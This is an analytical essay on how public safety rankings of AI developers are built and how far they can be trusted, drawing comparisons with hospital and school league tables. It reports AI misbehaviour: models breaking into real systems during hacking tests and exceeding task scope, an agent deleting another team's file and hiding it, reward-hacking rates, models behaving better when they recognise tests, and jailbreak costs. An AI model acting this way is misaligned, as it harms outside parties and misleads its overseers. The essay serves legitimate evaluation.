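# What public rankings of AI developers' safety can and cannot reliably show

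## What AI safety rankings are and how they are made

An AI safety ranking is a public comparison that orders the companies building advanced AI models by how well an outside body thinks they handle those models' risks. Several groups make such comparisons. The most widely reported is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute asks a panel of experts to give companies American-style letter grades. In the July 2026 edition, no company earned more than a C+, and three of the nine failed.

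Journalists mostly report the grades and rankings. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the top grade in its headline, but also warned that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. How much a C+ should change a reader's view of Anthropic depends first on how the panel arrived at it.

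### Terms

*Developers* are the companies being judged, and a *rater* is the outside body that judges them. A *rating* is the score or grade a rater gives, such as a C+ for Anthropic or, in health care, two stars out of three for a hospital. A *ranking*, or league table, lists developers or hospitals in order of their ratings. Anthropic might come first among nine developers, for example, or a hospital twentieth among the heart-surgery units in its state. A developer can rank first even if every developer gets a failing rating.

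Rankings are built from *indicators*, the single items that a rater scores. A hospital indicator might be the share of patients who wait more than four hours in an emergency department. An indicator for AI developers might be whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy, which tells staff how to report a danger and protects them when they do. Raters often group indicators into *domains*, then weight and add the results into one number, the *composite score*. England's health ministry once combined waiting times, finances and cleanliness into a single star rating for each hospital, and the Future of Life Institute combines six domains into a score of 2.66 for Anthropic.

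People who assess hospitals have long sorted their indicators by a scheme that the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed in 1966. *Structure measures* record what an institution has, such as a hospital's intensive-care beds or an AI developer's executive officer for risk. *Process measures* record what it does, such as giving heart-attack patients aspirin on arrival or testing, before a model's release, whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. *Outcome measures* record what results, such as deaths within thirty days of an operation or harm to people from a developer's models. Patients and the public ultimately care about outcomes, so structure and process measures are useful to them only to the extent that they are associated with better outcomes.

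Nearly every AI rating refers to developers' *safety frameworks*, their published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a good framework as consisting mainly of if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability, the developer must have safeguards of a stated strength in place or pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the conditions for halting development, the timing of tests and some form of oversight among the usual contents. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other developers have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre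 for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Frameworks now have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office.

### The AI Safety Index

The index comes out twice a year, and the Summer 2026 edition is the fourth. Staff at the Future of Life Institute first choose which developers to grade. For this edition, they checked the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, considered whether each developer was still investing in frontier models, and made sure to include at least one developer each from North America, Europe and Asia. They chose Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. DeepSeek had no model in the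 top ten at the time, but the staff kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

They then settled on 37 indicators in six domains, 35 of them carried over from the edition before:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) covers testing: which dangerous abilities a developer tests for, whether outsiders get access before release, whether it pays people who find flaws.
- Current Harms (9) mixes four sets of scores on public safety benchmarks with items on watermarking, privacy and safeguards against tampering. The two new indicators are also here, one on serious incidents and the developer's response to them, the other on military use.
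- Safety Frameworks (4) takes the published policy apart into how it identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- Existential Safety (4) asks whether a developer has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and whether it does or supports research to that end.
- Governance and Accountability (4) has one indicator for the company's legal structure and three for whistleblowing.
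- Information Sharing (10) ranges from publishing the standing instructions that steer a model to signing voluntary codes and lobbying on AI laws. One of the ten is whether the developer answered the institute's own survey.

The staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from developers' publications, but also from benchmark results and press reports. To fill the gaps, they emailed developers a 35-question survey on April 20 about whistleblowing, outside testing, safety practices and internal use of models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the index began that xAI had not replied. The staff put all of this into a grading sheet for each domain. The sheets also summarised Chinese regulation, the EU code and the relevant American state laws, so that the reviewers could see what a developer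 already has to do where it operates.

Seven outside experts graded the developers. Six are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Not every reviewer graded every domain. For each domain they graded, reviewers read a sheet and gave each developer a single letter grade. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could base a Risk Assessment grade mainly on outside testing while another gave more thought to the developer's own experiments. The sheets describe an absolute standard for each letter, so there is no quota of As or Fs. The institute publishes extracts from the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential.

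The rest is arithmetic. Each letter has a value on the American grade-point scale: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F. Then, for each developer:

domain score = mean of the grades from the reviewers who graded that domain

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

A domain with four indicators therefore counts for as much as a domain with ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each indicator in Existential Safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each one in Information Sharing for 1/60.

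The table gives the results, beside the overall scores from the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Developer | Overall score | Grade | Score, Dec. 2025 | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
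| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.31 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.08 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.17 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 1.02 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
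| Mistral | 0.33 | F | none | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anyone who turns Anthropic's six letters back into numbers gets an average of 2.55, somewhat under the published 2.66. The likely reason is that the institute averages the exact domain scores and rounds each one down to a letter only for display. The same rounding explains what happened to OpenAI, whose score slipped by 0.03 and whose grade went from C+ to C, because a C+ starts at 2.3. (One passage of the Summer 2026 text still has OpenAI on a C+. The C in the table fits the rule that all the other overall grades follow.)

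The top three hardly moved between the two editions. Scores changed more lower in the ranking, where xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, while Meta gained 0.22 points and rose two places. Some of that movement may come from changes in the assessment, since both new indicators were added to the Current Harms category and Robert Trager of Oxford joined the panel. But the reviewers also had specific complaints about xAI. They cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors, and they found that its framework names nobody with authority to decide what happens when a model crosses a danger threshold.

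The comments also explain why the top developers got low grades. Reviewers judged that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for AI beyond human level, and that these three outscored the rest in Existential Safety only because they publish more research and support more outside researchers. None of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps a person cause serious harm, on the flagship model under review. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and the top three had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came near a danger threshold. Axios chose this last finding for its headline.

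### Narrower ratings

The other raters cover only part of safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, rates only the text of safety frameworks. At SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion, for example, is whether the framework states the most risk the developer is willing to accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths. On a seven-step scale, a framework gets 0% for this criterion if it never mentions the matter and 50% if it covers it decently but with important gaps.

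One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups of criteria and a second did it for governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. For each of the 780 pairs of developer and criterion, they published the score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Outsiders can therefore dispute any individual score, which they cannot do with the confidential grades of the AI Safety Index.

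Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, was third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately aspirational, and Stelling and colleagues say that nobody in the industry yet meets them. But a developer that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would score 54%. SaferAI still updates its ratings, most recently in July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute. The paper's 34%, however, is for the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

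Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they tell the public about their models, whether or not the information is favourable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third annual edition, which has 100 indicators covering a model's inputs (data, labour, computing power), its properties and its use in the world. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. It asks each company to submit a report on its own practices and compiles the information itself if the company does not, as it did for Anthropic and five others in 2025. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest mark in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all ranked in the middle.

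The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of transparency. They have direct evidence for part of it, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. However, the indicators also changed for the first time in 2025, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several of them harder to satisfy, so the 17-point drop cannot all be due to developers disclosing less. The December 2025 edition is the latest.

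A third scheme checks whether companies kept their promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models with simulated attacks and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had met them. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, and the average was 53%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which means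 the team did not find sufficient public evidence that they had done so. These companies may still have kept their promise, since only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything. The team describes the study as a one-off analysis, and it has no later edition.

The last of the group is AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025. He listed actions that developers could take to prevent a catastrophe and used public information to score each developer on them. His scope was broad, closer to that of the AI Safety Index than to SaferAI's. He scored harshly, giving Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues. He was also unusually frank about the scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information,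 though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

These schemes share some of their evidence. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute took its four Safety Frameworks indicators and the evidence behind them from SaferAI, and its record of developers' safety research partly from AI Lab Watch, but its own panel assigned the grades. The panel and SaferAI both rate Anthropic's framework the strongest, but their agreement is weaker support for that conclusion than it would be if they had collected evidence separately. They disagree about Meta, which SaferAI puts a point above Google DeepMind and the panel puts well below it.

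### Older league tables

Governments were publishing ratings of hospitals and schools long before anyone rated AI developers. Since 1990, New York State's health department has published hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were before surgery. Figures for individual surgeons became public soon after, when a newspaper sued for them. In England, the government has published every secondary school's exam results since 1992, and newspapers turn them into league tables each year. Later versions also report how much progress pupils make.

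The other two schemes attached consequences to the score. Between 2001 and 2005, the National Health Service in England rated each of its hospital organisations from zero to three stars, based largely on whether it met waiting-time targets, and the chief executive of a zero-star hospital could expect to lose their job. In the United States, Florida began grading its schools from A to F in 1999. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every state to test pupils yearly in reading and mathematics, and set escalating penalties for schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly missed their targets.

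Researchers have studied all four for decades, and they could check the ratings against outcomes. Hospitals record deaths and schools record exam results, in large numbers every year. Statisticians could therefore test whether a hospital's rank predicted how its next patients would fare, and economists could study how teachers responded when their school risked a bad grade. There is no comparable record for AI developers. The oldest of their ratings dates from 2023, and the disasters that most worry the raters have not happened, so nobody can yet check the grades against them.

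## What the scores measure and how far that is from safety

Since nobody can check the grades against disasters, the step from "Anthropic ranks above Mistral" to "Anthropic is safer than Mistral" has to rest on an argument. The argument needs three premises:

1. The indicators show what each developer actually does.
2. What the developer does, in the respects that the rater scores, lowers risk.
3. The indicators cover the risks that matter.

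Together they determine a ranking's *validity*, the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. A rater could describe every developer's conduct perfectly and still mislead readers if that conduct didn't affect whether anyone got hurt.

### From documents to practice

Some of the AI Safety Index's indicators can be scored directly from public documents, because the documents are what they measure. All ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain concern what a developer publishes, signs or says, and the four Safety Frameworks indicators grade a published text. Anyone can check, for example, whether OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice. Many of the other 23 indicators are harder to check, such as whether a developer tests its models thoroughly or whether its staff could report a danger without losing their jobs. For these, the panel often has to rely on what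 the developer writes about itself.

The Future of Life Institute is open about the problem. It cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a developer that does little from one that merely publishes little. Mistral's F in Risk Assessment could mean either. (The panel had other grounds for marking Mistral down, including its weak results on safety benchmarks.)

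The panel does not take every document at face value. Meta's whistleblowing policy reads reasonably well, for example, but reviewers knew that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which they thought undermined the policy. One of the July edition's main findings is that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying conflict with those reassurances. The institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This is sensible, but it also applies to much of the evidence behind the grades.

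SaferAI bases its ratings entirely on documents, and Stelling and colleagues expect this to cause errors. The ratings may underrate a developer that manages risk well but writes little down, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. Their example of a broken promise is xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports them. Grok 4 also exceeded the danger thresholds for hacking ability in an earlier draft of the framework, and the final version, published a month after the model, no longer contained them. xAI still earned 31% for modelling how risks could turn into harm, the second-highest mark of the twelve developers, because it had published concrete threat scenarios.

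Even a promise that a developer keeps may be a poor one. Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework describes a process, and they cannot tell whether the process is any good. A developer could get credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack the expertise to find problems. They argue that developers should put these practices in writing, so a low score is a legitimate criticism whatever a developer does in private. That is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of public accountability, but it does less to show that the developer with 34% is more careful than the one with 20%.

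A more direct check is to show outsiders a developer's internal evidence and see whether they change their minds. METR has done this several times with Anthropic, which publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The practice began with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR also saw the unredacted text of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but called for more analysis in places.

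In May 2026, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that did not come from Anthropic's private files. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing it.

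Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered stronger models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This time, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

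That review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. In November, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but judged that the report understated the speed-up and that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

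METR never rejected Anthropic's main conclusion in these reviews, but the fuller evidence in the last two made the company look less in control than its public documents had. Anthropic was also unaware of some problems itself. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so even completely candid answers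 to the Future of Life Institute's spring survey could not have revealed it.

All of this concerns only Anthropic, which chose to let reviewers in. It could redact METR's reviews and could have vetoed the one on misalignment, though it did neither for that review. Nobody knows whether a similar review of xAI or Alibaba Cloud would turn up more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that outsiders can assess several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that pilot, which examined the risk from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside the companies. The other five developers in the AI Safety Index did not take part.

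Documents therefore provide some evidence of practice, but it is uneven. A developer that publishes detailed results of tests for dangerous abilities has almost certainly run such tests, whereas one that publishes nothing may or may not have. Large differences in what developers document probably reflect some real difference in what they do, but small ones could easily come from how they write it up.

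### From practice to lower risk

Even if the documents were accurate, it would still be unclear how much the practices they describe reduce risk. Health researchers have been able to measure this for hospitals by comparing what hospitals do with how many of their patients die.

Rachel Werner and Eric Bradlow, in *Relationship Between Medicare's Hospital Compare Performance Measures and Mortality Rates* (2006), studied 3,657 American hospitals. They used ten process measures that the government published for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, such as whether heart-attack patients got aspirin on arrival. They compared hospitals at the 75th percentile on these measures with those at the 25th. After adjustment for how sick patients were, the better performers' death rate for heart attack was lower by 0.5 percentage points in hospital, 0.6 points within thirty days and 1.2 points within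 a year. For the other two conditions, the differences were half a point or less. Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues reported in *Hospital Quality for Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2006) that process measures for heart attack together explained only 6% of the variation in thirty-day death rates among 962 hospitals.

Some rough arithmetic shows what links this weak could do to an AI ranking. Explaining 6% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Suppose that practice is as loosely related to risk among AI developers as it was among these hospitals, and that a rater's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with what developers really do. If the scores carry no other information about risk, the two correlations multiply:

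correlation of score with safety = 0.7 × 0.24 ≈ 0.17

chance that the higher scorer of a random pair is safer = 1/2 + arcsin(0.17)/π ≈ 55%

The second line assumes that scores and risks follow a normal distribution. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. But the 0.7 is invented, and the hospital figure may well be too pessimistic for AI. Most American hospitals already gave most heart-attack patients aspirin, so differences in that practice could explain little of the difference in deaths. AI developers differ much more, from those that publish extensive safety tests to those that publish almost none.

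Aspirin does reduce deaths from heart attacks, despite the weak hospital results. In the ISIS-2 trial of 1988, doctors randomly gave more than 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks either aspirin or a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group and 11.8% of the placebo group had died of heart or blood-vessel disease. Once a trial has proved that a treatment saves lives, comparing how often hospitals use it can work better than comparing their death rates. Jonathan Mant and Nicholas Hicks made this case in *Detecting Differences in Quality of Care* (1995). They used trial results to estimate how much hospitals' heart-attack death rates would differ if some used proven treatments more than others, and found that a rater would need far fewer patients to detect the difference by counting treatments than by counting deaths.

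Suppose two hospitals are alike except that one gives aspirin to 90% of its heart-attack patients and the other to 60%. In the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin lowered the death rate by 2.4 percentage points, so the hospitals' death rates should differ by 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the hospitals at the usual 5% significance level, a rater needs records of about 30 patients from each if counting aspirin use, but about 27,000 from each if counting deaths.

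The advantage disappears when nobody has proved that the practice being scored improves outcomes. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. A league table that gave hospitals credit for prescribing these two drugs would have ranked them higher for a practice that increased deaths.

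At least for catastrophes, no indicator in the AI ratings has evidence behind it as good as the evidence for aspirin. Stelling and colleagues borrowed their criteria from industries that learned what works from decades of accidents. Frontier AI developers have to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared, and some of those lessons may not transfer. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the typical framework and the best current provisions would improve safety substantially, on the explicit assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk.

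The assumption is more plausible for some practices than for others. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons acts directly on one route to harm, and testers can measure how hard it is to get past. Testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if the developer acts on the results. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed danger threshold to a release decision, so even excellent tests there might change nothing. They raised a similar concern about research into reading a model's internal workings and its written reasoning, commenting that "detection is not prevention". A company's legal structure is even less directly connected to any particular harm. It might matter a great deal in a crisis, when directors have to choose between safety and revenue, but nobody has yet observed many such choices.

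### What a clean record can show

It would be convenient if the developers' record so far could settle the matter. Count as a catastrophe the kind of event that safety frameworks exist to prevent, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon that someone built with a model's help. None of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index has caused one in the roughly three years since the first ratings, which makes 27 developer-years. If each developer causes catastrophes at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−27λ). The upper limit of the 95% confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

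e^(−27λ) = 0.05

λ = ln(20)/27 ≈ 3/27 ≈ 0.11

The clean record is therefore compatible with a rate of 11% a year, or about one catastrophe per developer every nine years. For a single developer with three clean years, the upper limit is about one catastrophe a year, which rules out almost nothing. Showing that one developer's rate was below 1% would take 300 clean years. Telling a developer with a 1% rate from one with a 2% rate would take about 2,400 years of observing each, with the same 80% chance of success as in the aspirin example. All nine developers have the same clean record, so it gives no reason to rank one above another.

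Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the calculation assumes a constant rate. The models are becoming more capable every year, so three safe years with weaker models are little evidence that the next three will be safe with stronger ones.

Smaller harms are more frequent, and a rater could in principle count them, but the AI Safety Index does little of this. The Future of Life Institute describes the index's Current Harms domain as covering demonstrated outcomes, but the benchmark results there record only how a model answers test questions. Only one of the index's 37 indicators, the one on major safety incidents, is mainly a record of harm or near-harm that has already occurred. The institute warns that benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm because they miss much of what is hard to measure, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental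 health.

Another possibility is to study near misses, which teach air accident investigators a lot and which AI developers have now had too. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the AI platform Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems in July 2026, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. With the four break-ins by Claude models, the two highest-ranked developers in the AI Safety Index have both had models attack real organisations during testing.

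The incidents show that a developer can rank at the top and still have serious failures of containment, but they are not enough to conclude that the ranking is backwards. Both companies build models that are very good at hacking, and the Claude models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is standard in such tests. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have fewer incidents to report, unless a victim noticed first, as Hugging Face did. Incident counts will be weak evidence of which developer is safer until developers search for incidents in similar ways and disclose what they find.

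### What the indicators leave out

The AI Safety Index had no indicator specifically about keeping models contained during testing. The closest one covered developers' controls on their own internal use of models. The security of model weights is a larger omission. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring, which would make many other safety measures irrelevant. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much developers invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models instead. It also acknowledges that by focusing on practices it can document, it may undervalue safety culture, meaning roughly whether people in the company take safety seriously when nobody is checking.

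Developers are partly justified in keeping details of their defences secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But this secrecy means two developers with the same grade could differ greatly in how easily a foreign intelligence service could steal their best model. SaferAI covers security only through the commitments in developers' frameworks. The rankings therefore leave out most of what matters to a reader who thinks theft is the main danger.

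Tests of how models behave can fill some of the other gaps, because a tester can watch what a model does without having to trust its developer. However, scores on many older safety benchmarks rise with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely it correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were strong, including one of about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore raise its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, and present this as progress on safety. On other benchmarks the correlation was weak, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons it was strongly negative,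 because more capable models have more dangerous knowledge.

The finding means that a correlated benchmark adds little to what a capability ranking already shows. The benchmark still has some value, because a model that knows more may really mislead people less. Some later tests try to separate safety from capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark on which Ren also worked, tests how a model answers a question asked neutrally and then how it answers under pressure to lie. Larger models answered more accurately but were no more honest under pressure.

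Newer projects test safeguards and conduct more directly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker's 17 benchmarks cover risks from chemical weapons to loss of control over AI. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers do not end up training on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), testers run each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

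The nonprofit FAR.AI instead asked how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

These results support part of the AI Safety Index's ranking. Gray Swan and FAR.AI ran their own tests and published them after the index's panel had received its evidence, so the results are independent evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI lead. The match is weaker further down the ranking, where the panel puts Google DeepMind well above xAI, but both companies' models were easy to break in FAR.AI's test.

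A test result measures risk only indirectly. For chemical weapons, Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be 1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 51% for Astra and 1 − 0.943^50 ≈ 95% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban a suspicious user long before the fiftieth. FAR.AI measures the attacker's cost, which is closer to the actual risk, but this too leaves out whether the attacker could do anything with the answers.

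The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the usual interpretation of reward-hacking results. That may be right, but it is less certain that a model that rarely cheats on small tasks will behave well on large ones. A developer would need that to be true to cite a low cheating rate as evidence of safety. Anthropic's models do well on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks. Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with real internet access, the model went beyond the task's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Its cyber safeguards were off, so the test is weak evidence of how the released product behaves, but it does show how much the result can depend on the setting.

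Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave better than they otherwise would. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August risk report and says it may be more common than the company believes. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Good test results are therefore weak evidence about the risk that worries many of the raters most.

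Behavioural tests also measure individual models, while the rankings grade whole companies. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A business cannot tell from Google DeepMind's single C in the AI Safety Index which of these models it can trust with its files, and a regulator cannot tell from the three cheating rates whether Google would delay a release if its next model proved dangerous.

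## Whether the differences between developers exceed the error

Even a rater that measured the right things would measure them with some error. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud's, a difference few readers would consider meaningful. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is harder to judge. The scorecard gives scores to two decimal places without a margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether a second, equally qualified panel would also rank Anthropic above OpenAI.

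### Scores, error and shrinkage

Statisticians who study league tables start from a simple model:

observed score = true score + error

For a school, the true score is the average exam result it would get over an endless supply of pupils like its own. The error is the luck of having taught this year's class and not another. If luck has nothing to do with how good a school is, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the error. *Reliability* is the share that is real:

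reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

A reliability of 1 means that every difference in the table is real, while 0 means that the ranking is no better than a random order. When a school's score is an average over n pupils, its error variance is the variance between pupils divided by n, so large schools have more reliable scores than small ones.

Leckie and Goldstein (2009), in *The limitations of using school league tables to inform school choice*, give figures for 266 English secondary schools. Their scores come from the exams that pupils take at 16, with corrections for each pupil's earlier results and background. On their scale, the variance between schools was 0.046 and the variance between pupils in the same school was 0.397. The median year group had 190 pupils, which gives

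reliability = 0.046 ÷ (0.046 + 0.397/190) ≈ 0.96

With only 30 pupils, it would be 0.78.

The same number shows how far to trust an unusual score:

best estimate = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

If a school scores 0.5 above average, the best estimate of its true advantage is 0.48 with 190 pupils and 0.39 with 30. Statisticians call this adjustment towards the average *shrinkage*. It is needed because schools at the top of a table are more likely than others to have had a lucky year, and the luck usually doesn't repeat. Even if no school changes, top scores tend to fall the next year and bottom scores tend to rise, which is called *regression to the mean*. If an education minister sends inspectors to the ten lowest schools, their average score will probably rise even if the inspections have no effect.

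### What error did to older league tables

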